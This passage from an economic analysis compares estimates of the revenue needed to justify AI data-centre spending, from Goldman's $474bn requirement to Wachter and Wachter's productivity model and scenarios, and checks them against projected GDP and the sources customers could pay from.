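A large part of the backlog comes from a few AI labs, which rely on investors for much of their money. According to 赵, Goldman's research acknowledges this. The backlog's rapid growth also suggests a small number of very large contracts. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said the cloud backlog had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460bn. Thousands of ordinary businesses are unlikely to have signed up for more than $200bn of computing in three months.

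*Don't Look Up*, from the sceptical newsletter Where's Your Ed At, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies, apart from the hyperscalers, that spend more than $500m a year on AI computing. OpenAI is set to spend about $50bn in 2026, according to testimony in a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The newsletter assumes that Anthropic will spend the same, bringing the total to about $100bn. It estimates that customers would need to spend $360–435bn a year on computing to support the roughly $1tn of chips Nvidia expects to sell, enough for about 30 gigawatts.

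That is $12–14.5bn per gigawatt, slightly more than Goldman's $11.6bn. The newsletter and the bank therefore nearly agree on how much money the data centres need, but disagree about whether there will be enough customers to provide it.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217bn from investors, about twice what the newsletter expects them to spend on computing in all of 2026. The labs can therefore pay their cloud bills for some time even if their sales fall short of expectations, but later they will have to pay from revenue.

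The two labs' revenue is catching up with their computing bill. Their run rates added up to about $105bn in the summer of 2026, close to the $100bn bill. The comparison makes the labs' finances look better than they are, because it sets a run rate against a full year's bill and leaves out staff pay. Their commitments for later years are much larger than their present bills. If their revenue doubled again by 2028, it would be about $210bn. Even if they spent all of it on computing, that would be less than half of Goldman's $474bn. Other customers would have to provide the rest by renting computing directly, buying office software with AI in it or paying for advertising.

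### Circular deals

Some of the money that the labs spend on computing comes from the companies that sell them the computing. Suppose a cloud company buys $10bn of shares in a lab, and the lab spends the $10bn on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10bn of revenue, and records the share purchase as an investment rather than a cost. It has its cash back, less the cost of providing the computing, and it owns part of the lab, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet.

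If new investors later buy shares in the lab at a higher price, the cloud company can also report a gain on the shares it already holds. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6bn for the second quarter of 2026, which included $53.4bn of other income before tax, primarily from its investments in Anthropic. Taxed at 21%, that income would be about two-thirds of the quarter's profit. AWS's operating income, which excludes that income, was $16.6bn.

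The gains don't affect Goldman's calculation, which counts revenue, not share values. Revenue from the labs does matter, since their contracts are a large part of the backlog. Defenders of the deals can fairly point out that suppliers have long helped customers finance purchases, and that the loans and investments do no harm if the customers' own sales grow. Anthropic's growth suggests that at least some of the money is paying for services that outside customers want.

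Because of these deals, a lab's failure would damage both its cloud company's contracts and its investments. The deals also make cloud revenue weaker evidence of demand than it appears. Payments from end customers to the labs are better evidence, because that money has to come from outside the labs and cloud companies.

### Cheap open models

Even if demand for AI grows as Goldman expects, competition could push down the price. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a longstanding critic of the AI boom, thinks the industry will end up like airlines, with high costs and small margins. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) summarises his argument. The companies are all building roughly the same product, so they compete on price while paying for ever larger data centres. Customers can also switch to Chinese models,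 many of which anyone can download and run.

In June 2026 Microsoft itself was reportedly considering offering a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, in its Copilot Cowork assistant as a cheaper alternative to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive said that heavy users of the assistant can become very expensive to serve.

Goldman replies by distinguishing the labs from the owners of the computers. 智通财经's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) reports its reasoning that falling prices lead people to use AI for more things, and all of that use needs computing, whichever model they choose. Goldman expects basic AI services to become cheap commodities, while the most capable models keep more of their pricing power. It accepts that some capex will do better than the rest.

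Prices have some room to fall. 赵 cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that renting out AI chips brings in about $22.9bn a year per gigawatt and selling access to models about $30.4bn. Goldman's requirement is $11.6bn, so rental income could fall by almost half and still meet it. Under the strictest version of the return, the requirement is about $15.5bn and rental income could fall by about a third.

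The reply is weaker when a cheap model also uses less computing. If a company moves a task to a model that needs a fifth of the computing, it has to do five times as many tasks to keep the same number of chips busy. Use may well grow that fast, since cheap AI makes many new uses worthwhile, but nobody has shown that it will. Businesses can also run open models on their own machines or rent from smaller cloud companies.

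Open models also make the backlog less secure. If OpenAI or Anthropic lost customers to cheaper rivals, a hyperscaler might find new tenants, but its current contracts are with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hyperscalers could therefore take large losses on those contracts even if total demand holds up.

At Goldman's technology conference in September, companies said they were moving from using as much AI as possible to getting more out of each unit they pay for. Goldman takes this shift as a sign that AI is paying off and that businesses will buy more, while Bernstein and Cummings take it as a sign that customers have started to watch their bills. Cloud revenue for 2027 should show which interpretation is right.

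### Why the estimates differ

Goldman's $474bn a year is much lower than the $2.4–3.0tn a year by 2030 in Williams's comparison, but it covers less spending. Goldman expects the same companies to spend another $4.14tn from 2028 to 2030, and leaves the return on that money for a separate discussion. Adding the $4.14tn to the $1.73tn gives $5.87tn, close to the $5.7tn that Bernstein and Cummings use for 2026 to 2030.

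If the later spending needs revenue at the same rate, the revenue required rises from $474bn to about $1.6tn a year once all the equipment is running. 赵 extends the calculation in a similar way and estimates that the later spending needs $3.4tn over three years, on top of the $1.42tn.

Running costs explain most of the remaining difference. Goldman counts only the cost of operating the data centres, which takes about 7% of revenue, while Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that operating costs take half. A lab has to pay researchers and sales staff as well as its computing bill, so end customers have to pay much more than the owner of the data centre receives. If costs took half of revenue in Goldman's calculation, its $1.6tn would become about $3.0tn.

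| Step | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Goldman's calculation, capex of 2026 and 2027 | $0.47tn |
| Adding Goldman's forecast capex for 2028 to 2030 | about $1.6tn |
| Running costs of half of revenue instead of 7% | about $3.0tn |

These steps are a rough reconstruction. They assume that everything the companies buy from 2026 to 2030 is working at the same time, which could be true only briefly, around the start of 2031, because by then the first chips will be five years old.

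The required return makes much less difference to the estimates. Goldman's 15% is equivalent to about 10% once the payments are discounted, close to the 10% that Van Nieuwerburgh uses. Applying Goldman's method to the $5tn in J.P. Morgan's estimate gives about $1.4tn a year, more than twice the $650bn that J.P. Morgan reported.

Some estimates also count more companies. Goldman Sachs puts AI-related investment worldwide at about $1tn in 2026, including $581bn in the United States. That figure includes private companies and firms in Asia, which the usual hyperscaler totals leave out. Bain's $6tn a year by 2031 is for the whole industry.

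The sceptics and Goldman can therefore both be right, because the data centres of 2026 and 2027 may pay for themselves while the much larger spending planned for 2028 to 2030 does not. Goldman's figure applies to money that the companies have mostly spent or committed, and the sceptics' to a plan that the companies can still change. Analysts expect spending to stay high, with average forecasts of $1.1–1.2tn for each year from 2027 to 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

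## The view that the spending signals a productivity boom

The sceptics and Goldman use the companies' capex to work out how much revenue it requires. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, who works at the investment firm Point72, use the same capex as evidence about the technology. They reason that companies don't knowingly invest at a loss, so a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres must expect them to earn at least its cost of capital. Economists call this method, which infers people's beliefs from how they spend their money, revealed preference.

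### Why a jump in productivity leads to a building boom

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector, yearly output Y depends on the capital stock K, which is the value of its equipment and buildings, and on productivity z:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Owners of capital receive a share α of output, set at one third. More capital raises output, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. One more dollar of capital adds α × (z/K)^(1−α) to yearly output.

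A company keeps building until that dollar brings in only as much as it costs. The yearly cost is the required return r plus the rate δ at which equipment loses value. In the AI sector the two add up to 40%, so the last dollar has to bring in 40 cents a year. Solving for K gives the stock that the company wants:

K = z × (α / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

Better technology raises z and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, so the desired stock rises in the same proportion as productivity.

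If productivity jumps to 2.7 times its old level, the next dollar of servers brings in about 77 cents a year, nearly twice the 40 cents investors require. The company then builds more, and each addition lowers the return, until the stock is 2.7 times its old size and the next dollar brings in 40 cents again.

Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, rises by 93%, so the existing equipment immediately produces 93% more. New equipment then brings output up to 2.7 times its old level. The 2.7 figure therefore partly reflects the additional equipment.

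### Where the 2.7 comes from

To estimate the starting capital stock, Wachter and Wachter assume that the five hyperscalers' $155bn of capex in 2022 only replaced what wore out. If that was a quarter of the stock, the stock was worth $620bn.

They then add $1,090bn for 2027 to the $1,362bn of capex from 2024 to 2026, which includes their June forecast for 2026, for a total of $2,452bn. They estimated the 2027 figure from customer contracts and lease commitments because no company had issued guidance. Without Oracle, the 2027 figure is $985bn, close to the $1tn that Fitzgerald expects from the other four companies.

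For simplicity, they suppose that productivity jumped just before 2024 and that the companies bought all the missing capital in the first year. If productivity rose by a factor X, the companies spent $155bn on replacement that year and 620 × (X − 1) on expansion. In each of the next three years they replaced a quarter of the larger stock, which cost 155 × X. In billions of dollars:

155 + 620 × (X − 1) + 3 × 155 × X = 2,452

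The solution is X = 2.69, which implies a stock of about $1.67tn. The required return doesn't appear in the equation because it is the same before and after the jump.

It does affect the GDP gain. Each dollar of AI capital has to earn its owners 40 cents a year. Owners receive a third of output, so each dollar of capital requires $1.20 of output a year. The extra $1.05tn of capital therefore produces about $1.26tn a year, or roughly 5% of the model's economy before the boom. The AI sector's total output, including what it produced before the boom, rises to $2.0–2.3tn a year, a little below the $2.4–3.0tn of extra revenue in Williams's comparison.

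Other assumptions change the result. The table applies the same formulas to several alternatives.

| Assumption | Rise in productivity | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's baseline | 2.7 times | about 5% |
| Capex in 2027 is no higher than the $755bn of 2026 | 2.4 times | about 4% |
| AI capital loses 15% of its value a year | 2.2 times | about 5% |
| Half of the capex in 2022 had nothing to do with AI | 4.4 times | about 5% |
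| The companies expanded gradually | 3.5 times | about 8% |
| The companies already saw a 50% yearly chance of another boom | 1.9 times | about 3% |
| Capital receives half of the AI sector's output | 2.7 times | about 3.5% |

The 15% rate allows for buildings and power equipment, which outlast chips. Wachter and Wachter calculate the factor of 2.2 themselves but prefer to keep 2.7.

If half of the $155bn baseline was unrelated to AI and continued at the same rate, the productivity factor rises to 4.4 but applies to a starting stock half as large. The extra capital is still $1.05tn, so the GDP gain is unchanged.

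Gradual expansion matters more because the companies spent far more in 2026 than in 2024, so less of what they bought will have worn out by the end of 2027. Adding each year's capex to the stock and subtracting a quarter for wear gives a stock of $2.16tn by then. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter put the factor at 3.4 to 5.0 if most of the expansion came late.

Companies may also build because they hope for another jump in productivity and want to have capacity ready. In the model, a 50% chance of a jump in the following year raises the desired stock by 78%, even if productivity has not changed. Wachter and Wachter assume that this hope does not affect spending before 2028, which they admit is unrealistic. If it already affected spending in 2024, much of the spending anticipates a future jump, and the gain that companies think they have already made is much smaller.

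Capital's share is also uncertain. One third is a common figure for a whole economy, but the share may be higher for data centres because they employ few people. If the owners of AI capital receive half of output, the GDP gain falls to about 3.5%.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance in 2030. In a June 2026 call, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter explained that they chose even odds because nobody knows whether another boom will come. This gives three scenarios, with no further booms, one or two. They call the most extreme scenario "singularity", a term for technological change so fast that nobody can foresee where it leads.

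| | Probability | AI sector's share of output | GDP gain from AI | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | | 3% | | $155bn |
| Moderate: no further boom | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441bn |
| Transformative: one more | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186bn |
| Singularity: two more | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192bn |

The gains come on top of about 19% of ordinary growth over the seven years from 2024 to 2030. They arrive in full only when the companies finish building, which could take until the early 2030s. Even the moderate gain is far larger than most estimates based on the tasks AI can do at work.

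The average gain across the scenarios is about 26%, more than half of which comes from the singularity. If the yearly chance of another boom were 20% instead of 50%, the average would fall to about 12%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, recommends using the moderate scenario for decisions and treats the other two as unlikely extremes. This conflicts with the model, which gives a 75% chance of at least one more boom.

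Wachter and Wachter reduce the chance of a boom to 4% a year after 2030, a figure they derive from share prices. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a dividend yield of about 1%. If investors require a return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. The model's AI sector grows that fast on average if a boom of this size arrives about once in 25 years. The estimate is too high if shares are overpriced. It also counts only dividends, although American companies return a great deal of cash by buying back shares.

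### A real boom can end in a slump

In the moderate scenario, the productivity gain is real and the companies were right to build, but their yearly AI investment still falls to $441bn. That is about 60% below the $1,090bn forecast for 2027 and not much more than they spent in 2025. Investment falls because most of the 2027 money pays for expansion, which stops when the capital stock is large enough. After that, the companies only replace a quarter of the stock each year, which costs $441bn if the stock is $1.76tn. If the stock reaches $2.16tn by the end of 2027, replacement costs about $540bn a year, still only half of 2027 spending.

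Investment could fall unevenly if no boom arrives. In the simplest version of the model, where companies adjust at once, they spend $1.7tn in 2028 to be ready for a possible boom in 2029. Without the boom, they spend $741bn in 2029, and in 2030 they want to get rid of about $460bn of equipment. Real companies can't build or sell data centres that quickly, so Wachter and Wachter also use a version in which companies close a third of the gap between the equipment they have and the equipment they want each year.

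Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that if everyone came to believe no further boom was coming, there would be "a massive slowdown in investment". The economy would keep the higher level of output but grow more slowly, and she expects people would call AI a disappointment. Chipmakers and data centre builders could find that outcome hard to distinguish from a bubble bursting.

In the model, companies keep spending the $1.1–1.2tn a year that analysts expect only if there is a second boom, as in the transformative scenario, where spending settles at $1.19tn a year. Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts 188 gigawatts of new American capacity by 2032, which would require even more investment. At his cost of $41bn per gigawatt, that capacity is worth about $7.7tn, which is between the model's stock of $4.7tn after two booms and $12.8tn after three.

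### What Amodei and Musk forecast

Some heads of AI companies expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to something like 10–15% a year (Moll and Imas, 2026, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, said in May 2026 that the economy would probably be twice its current size in "5, maybe 6 years", which means growth of 12–15% a year. He also endorsed a post in which Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

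Including ordinary growth, the singularity scenario averages roughly 9% a year from 2024 to 2030, so both men's forecasts are above the model's range.

Wachter and Wachter also estimate the output implied by Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he now expects by about 2028. They interpret it as the equivalent of 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52tn in total. That is about 22 times what their AI sector produces at the end of 2027, and reaching it would take about three more booms, one more than in the singularity scenario.

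Musk has also forecast that within five years companies will be adding a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing in space every year. If the equipment lasts four years, about 1,000 gigawatts would eventually be in use. Wachter and Wachter match this to the $13tn stock of the singularity scenario by assuming a cost of $12.5bn per gigawatt. At the $41–42bn that Van Nieuwerburgh and Goldman use, $13tn buys only a little over 300 gigawatts, so Musk's forecast would be well beyond the singularity scenario too.

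SpaceX told investors in a May 2026 filing that the market for its AI business could be worth $26.5tn a year. Of that, $22.7tn is an estimate of the size of the whole digital economy. In the moderate scenario, the AI sector's expected output does not pass $10tn until about 2054. Jessica Wachter takes the filing seriously because securities law forbids companies to mislead investors, and because Musk would lose more money than anyone if he were wrong. But the law does not require forecasts to be realistic, and the filing helped SpaceX raise money.

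Moll and Imas, two economists who criticize the executives' forecasts, expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast but think the economy will take much longer to benefit. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. The transformative scenario, which is the model's middle case, comes to about 5% a year with ordinary growth included. That is close to their baseline, although they expect that pace over a longer period.

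### Whether the companies could be wrong

A caller asked Jessica Wachter whether the argument assumes that the investments are rational, and she agreed that it does. She defended the assumption by pointing out that the largest American companies have invested quite successfully over the past 20 years. The host, Teddy Downey, replied that much of their growth came from buying competitors, and that most of Meta's own large projects had failed.

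Windfall Trust makes the more basic objection that the beliefs needed to justify companies' spending may be false. Wachter and Wachter accept this. Their slides describe 2.7 as a lower bound on what managers believe, because managers who expect returns above the cost of capital must expect a larger boom. But if managers are too optimistic, 2.7 is an upper bound on the real gain. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) accordingly describes the spending as a bet that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years.

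Productivity statistics give some evidence on whether the investment is paying off. In the model, the AI sector's output nearly doubles as soon as the boom arrives, before the companies build anything. This jump alone would raise GDP by about 3%, and the calibration dates it to before 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effects on overall productivity growth appear small so far. The economists think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI, though they also find that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast.

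Wachter and Wachter reply that the boom is in the investment data "but not yet in productivity data", because output does not reach its full gain until capital has caught up. But in their model, more than half of that gain comes earlier. The Federal Reserve evidence therefore counts against the claim that a boom of this size has already happened. The companies may still be right to expect one, but in that case their spending is evidence only of what they expect.

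Timing matters as much to this view as to the sceptics' view. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the productivity growth might arrive in 2028 or not until 2034, and a boom in 2034 would come too late to repay the cost of chips bought in 2026.

#### Racing and holding back

Companies can overbuild even when each one acts sensibly. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that when companies race for a prize that mostly goes to the winner, they invest more in total than would be best for them as a group. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100bn to the winner, and each thinks it has a 60% chance. Each is willing to spend up to $60bn, so together they could spend $120bn. An economist who inferred the market's value from their spending would overestimate it.

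Wachter and Wachter respond by calculating the productivity factor for each company separately, as if it were the only survivor. They get 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Each company's spending therefore implies high expectations, but if the companies expect to win the same customers, they cannot all be right. Wachter and Wachter accept that if some companies fail, there will be less capital and a smaller GDP gain.

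A company may also invest to protect its existing business. If Google has to add AI to its search engine to keep its advertisers, the spending is worthwhile for Google but may add little to the economy's output. Revealed preference cannot distinguish such spending from spending that creates something new.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. A company with few competitors can earn more by building less and keeping its prices high, so its capex would understate the productivity gain. Jessica Wachter thinks this is unlikely because the companies are "viciously competing", though Downey pointed out that Google has already lost two monopoly cases. Shortages have a similar effect, because companies might have spent more if they could have added capacity faster.

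#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that investors supply as much money as the companies want at a fixed rate of return, and that wages adjust smoothly. It also holds output in the rest of the economy constant, so an electrician who moves to a data centre project does not reduce output elsewhere. Shortages of money or workers would make the GDP gain smaller.

The model also assumes that other businesses gain nothing from using AI. All of the growth comes from the AI sector becoming larger, and Jessica Wachter agreed on the call that this makes the estimate too low. The omission is large because AI companies mainly sell tools that are supposed to make their customers more productive. If a law firm pays $100 for an assistant that saves it $300 of work, the model leaves out the firm's $200 gain. Readers can change many of the other assumptions in Wachter's spreadsheet, the *AI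 transition calculator*.

Even mistaken optimism could leave the economy better off. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a temporary rise in share prices can fund enough investment that the economy keeps a larger capital stock after the optimism fades. If share prices fall too early, the economy returns to where it started, but if they fall later, the capital remains and workers earn higher wages.

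Wachter and Wachter give similar historical examples. The fibre-optic cables of the 1990s are still in use, and American railways kept expanding until 1916. AI capital would not last as long. At the rate of wear they assume, less than a third of it would be left four years after the companies stopped investing.

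## Whether AI revenue forecasts fit the size of the economy

Estimates of the annual revenue AI needs by 2030 range from Goldman's $474bn to several trillion dollars. Customers have to pay this out of their incomes, so even if the technology works well, a forecast can fail because the economy is too small or grows too slowly. A five-step consistency test checks for this.

1. State the revenue, the year and which companies receive it.
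2. Choose the economy whose people and businesses will pay.
3. Project that economy's nominal GDP to the same year.
4. Calculate the revenue as a share of GDP, and the rise in revenue as a share of the rise in GDP.
5. Work out where customers will find the money.

The test uses nominal GDP because companies sell their services and repay their debts in the dollars of the day.

### The test for $2.4–3.0tn a year

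In Williams's comparison, the industry would need $2.4–3.0tn a year in revenue by 2030, on top of the roughly $500bn a year it earns now. Most of the money would go to the companies that own the data centres, and adding the chipmakers' sales would count the same dollars twice. The test is lenient because end customers would probably have to pay more than $2.4–3.0tn to cover labs' costs besides the computing they rent.

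The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts US GDP of $32.64tn in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). That is about $1tn more than Wachter and Wachter assumed. If GDP grows by 4% a year, roughly half from real growth and half from inflation, it will reach $38.2tn in 2030, $5.5tn more than in 2026.

The 4% may be slightly low. The IMF expects real growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026) and core inflation, which excludes food and energy, above 2% until mid-2028 (Xinhua, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). Together these forecasts suggest nominal growth of about 4.5% for the next year or two.

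| Economy that pays | GDP in 2026 | GDP in 2030 | $2.4–3.0tn as a share of 2030 GDP | As a share of the rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, growing 4% a year | $32.6tn | $38.2tn | 6.3–7.9% | 43–54% |
| US, growing 6% a year | $32.6tn | $41.2tn | 5.8–7.3% | 28–35% |
| World without China | about $105tn | about $126tn | 1.9–2.4% | 12–14% |
| World | $126tn | about $151tn | 1.6–2.0% | 10–12% |

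The last column is the harder test because households and businesses have already committed most of their present income to rent, wages, food and other bills, so a new expense this large has to come mostly out of growth. If Americans paid for everything and the economy grew by 4% a year, AI companies would have to collect about half of the growth in American incomes for four years. If the $2.4–3.0tn included today's $500bn, their share of the growth would still be 34–45%.

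Nominal growth of 6% is possible. US nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But that rate covers only one quarter, and real growth was 4.3% that quarter, up from 2.2% the quarter before. Four years of nominal growth at 6% instead of 4% would make the economy about $3.0tn larger in 2030, almost exactly the revenue required. Even if AI caused all of the extra growth, its sellers would have to collect 80–100% of it.

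If the extra growth came from inflation, companies could repay money borrowed for today's capex in less valuable dollars, though lenders would ask for higher interest on new loans.

American technology companies sell all over the world, so US GDP alone is too strict a benchmark. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast world output of $126.3tn in 2026, $131.9tn in 2027 and $158.4tn in 2031. Steady growth from 2027 to 2031 would put output at about $151tn in 2030, close to the $149.6tn the IMF (2025) had forecast six months earlier. The requirement looks modest against this total.

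World GDP is too large a base for these forecasts, however, because China, which accounts for about a sixth of it, has its own AI companies. One row of the table excludes China, assuming that its economy grows as fast as the rest of the world's. Growth is also becoming more concentrated. Kurtenbach reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in April, and many poorer countries that import energy have falling real incomes. These poorer countries are unlikely to add much to AI revenue by 2030.

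The true share probably lies between the US and world figures. If Americans paid half the forecast revenue, or $1.2–1.5tn, their spending would equal 3–4% of US GDP in 2030 and 22–27% of US GDP growth, assuming GDP grows 4% a year. The rest of the world, excluding China, would have to spend the equivalent of 8–10% of its growth.

Goldman's forecast of $474bn in AI revenue would be 1.2% of US GDP in 2030 and about 9% of US GDP growth, so the American economy alone could support it. Bain's forecast of $6tn in 2031 would be 15% of US GDP that year, or 3.8% of world GDP.

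The IMF's GDP forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so it is not an independent check on AI revenue forecasts. If customers did raise their AI spending sixfold, GDP would differ from the forecast, and would be higher if the spending made them more productive.

### Comparison with earlier technologies

AI revenue of $2.9–3.5tn, including the $500bn the industry already earns, would be 7.6–9.2% of US GDP in 2030. Official US statistics show that business investment in computers, communications equipment and software reached between 4% and 5% of GDP in 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom. Americans spent nearly 4% of GDP on electricity in the early 1980s, when power was expensive, and spend about 2% now. Computing and electricity both took decades to reach those levels.

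The 1.5% peak in telecommunications investment is the right comparison for AI capex but not for AI revenue, because it measures what phone companies spent on building, not what customers paid them. *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, quotes the research firm Omdia's forecast that people and businesses worldwide will pay $1.1–1.2tn for mobile service and $440–470bn for fixed broadband in 2030. The additional AI revenue would have to be one and a half to two times as large as both combined.

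An industry can take a larger share of spending than electricity or phones ever did, particularly if it does work that people used to do. These comparisons are therefore better evidence about how fast AI can grow than about how large it can become. AI would have to grow from about 1.5% of US GDP to more than 7% in four years.

### Where customers could find the money

Suppose the law firm from the earlier example sells $1,000 of advice a year. It pays $600 in wages and $100 for ordinary software, which leaves $300 of profit. It then buys an AI assistant for $100. The money for the assistant can come from extra sales, from wages, from the software budget or from profit.

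| Source of the $100 | Sales | Wages | Other software | AI | Profit | Contribution to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | $600 | $100 | $0 | $300 | $1,000 |
| New output | $1,100 | $600 | $100 | $100 | $300 | $1,100 |
| Wages | $1,000 | $500 | $100 | $100 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Other software | $1,000 | $600 | $0 | $100 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Profit | $1,000 | $600 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $1,000 |

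When a firm that sells advice buys a $100 AI assistant, the AI seller receives $100 whether or not the firm's sales rise, but GDP rises only if they do. The assistant is one of the firm's costs, so GDP includes it only as part of the price of the advice. AI revenue can therefore grow for years without the economy growing, as long as other incomes shrink.

**New output** is the only source of revenue that leaves nobody worse off, and it may not be big enough. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI adds 5% to GDP, or about $1.9tn in 2030. Even if the AI companies received all of it, they would need another $0.5–1.1tn from other sources.

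A firm that replaces staff with AI can pay for the AI out of the wages it saves. GDP stays the same at first, and rises later if the people who lost their jobs find other work. Much of the gain from earlier labour-saving machines reached the economy this way, over years or decades.

**Other software and advertising.** Business software and digital advertising budgets together are smaller than the required revenue. Capefearadvisors quotes forecasts of $1.1–1.4tn for worldwide spending on business software in 2030, and digital advertising was worth about $600bn in 2025. If AI took every dollar of both, it would bring in $1.7–2.0tn. Much of that money already goes to the companies building the data centres. Google and Meta earned about $420bn from advertising in 2025, and an advertiser who moves $100 from ordinary Google ads to AI-assisted ones adds nothing to Google's revenue.

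Firms may accept lower profits for a while to pay for AI, for instance because their rivals have bought it and they fear losing clients. American profits show no sign of this so far. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, corporate profits rose by $384bn in the second quarter of 2026 and by another $206bn in the third, both at annual rates. But these totals include the companies that sell AI, so they could hide lower profits among the companies that buy it.

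Competition can also pass the benefit to the law firm's clients. If every firm uses AI to work faster, fees may fall until the firms earn no more than before. Real GDP then rises because clients get more advice for their money, but nominal GDP may not. AI sellers need dollars, so they gain from cheaper legal advice only if clients buy much more of it.

If AI added no new output and US GDP still grew by 4% a year, income outside AI would grow by only 1.9–2.4% a year. That is about as fast as prices, so real incomes outside AI would barely grow for four years. Some of the money would return to the rest of the economy, because AI companies pay staff, electricity suppliers and shareholders. But most workers and businesses would still have flat real incomes, and they are the customers whose spending would have to keep AI revenue rising.

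### What it would take for wages to pay

PIMCO, a large investment manager, estimated how far labour savings alone could go. It started with $200bn of spending on servers, about a year's worth in 2025. Assuming $350,000 per server and typical use, it calculated that the servers could handle 4.9 billion monthly users. At $20 a month per user, the industry would earn about $1.2tn a year, or 4% of US GDP at the time.

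If the forecast AI revenue came only from paying workers less, labour's share of national income would have to fall by about 4 percentage points. PIMCO compares this with the 5-point fall between 2000 and 2010, when American companies moved much of their manufacturing abroad. It concludes that investors must be counting on AI to create new products as well as to make existing work cheaper.

The required number of users is very uncertain, since small changes in PIMCO's assumptions move it between 2 billion and 8 billion. Spending has also grown far beyond the level PIMCO started from. If 65–70% of the roughly $800bn of capex in 2026 goes on servers and networking equipment, the same arithmetic gives about 13 billion monthly users, more than the number of people alive. At $20 a month each, they would pay a little over $3tn a year. PIMCO expected some of the users to be software agents, but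 now most of them would have to be.

Labour's share would fall by 6–8 percentage points by 2030 if Americans paid all of the required $2.4–3.0tn out of wages. That is 1.6–2.0 points a year, three to four times as fast as in the 2000s. If Americans paid half, the share would fall by 3–4 points, less than in the 2000s but over four years instead of ten.

These figures assume that AI sellers receive every dollar employers save, which would leave employers no reason to reorganise their work. If employers kept half the saving, pay would have to fall by twice as much, or 13–16 points of national income in the case where Americans supply all the revenue. Pay is a little over half of US national income, so it would have to fall by 25–30% by 2030. New jobs for displaced workers would make the fall smaller, but it is so large that US labour savings are very unlikely to supply most of the revenue in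 time.

### How much of the value sellers keep

The capture share is the fraction of AI's value to customers that sellers receive as revenue. If a law firm pays $100 for an assistant that saves it $300 of work, the capture share is a third. Dividing the required revenue by the capture share gives the value that AI must create for customers.

| Capture share | Value AI must create each year | Share of US GDP in 2030 | Share of world GDP in 2030 |
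|---|---|---|---|
| One half | $4.8–6.0tn | 13–16% | 3–4% |
| One third | $7.2–9.0tn | 19–24% | 5–6% |
| One tenth | $24–30tn | 63–79% | 16–20% |

GDP doesn't capture all of AI's value to customers. A firm that uses an AI assistant to save $300 of wages is $300 better off, before the cost of the assistant, even if the country's output hasn't changed. GDP also doesn't count the time people save at home. So AI could be worth $7tn to its users without adding $7tn to GDP, but they will stop paying if they don't notice the benefit.

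Past evidence suggests that innovators keep very little of the value they create. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus, of Yale University, estimated that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Customers received nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

Nordhaus's 2.2% is the share of an innovation's value that innovators kept as profit above a normal return on their investment. Most of the required AI revenue covers ordinary costs such as chips, buildings, power and a normal return, so dividing the required $2.4–3.0tn by 2.2% wrongly implies that AI must create $109–136tn of value, about the size of the world economy. An AI service worth $1,000 to its users could bring in $300 of revenue, a capture share of 30%, but only $22 of extra profit.

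His estimate is therefore weak evidence that the data centres won't earn back their cost. It is stronger evidence against share prices that depend on AI companies earning unusually high profits for a long time.

AI sellers may also keep more of the value they create than earlier innovators did. A rival can copy an idea for almost nothing, but still has to pay for computing each time a customer uses a copied AI model. Few companies can afford to build the largest data centres, which limits competition among their owners. Sellers can also charge by the task and base the price on the wages of the person who used to do it.

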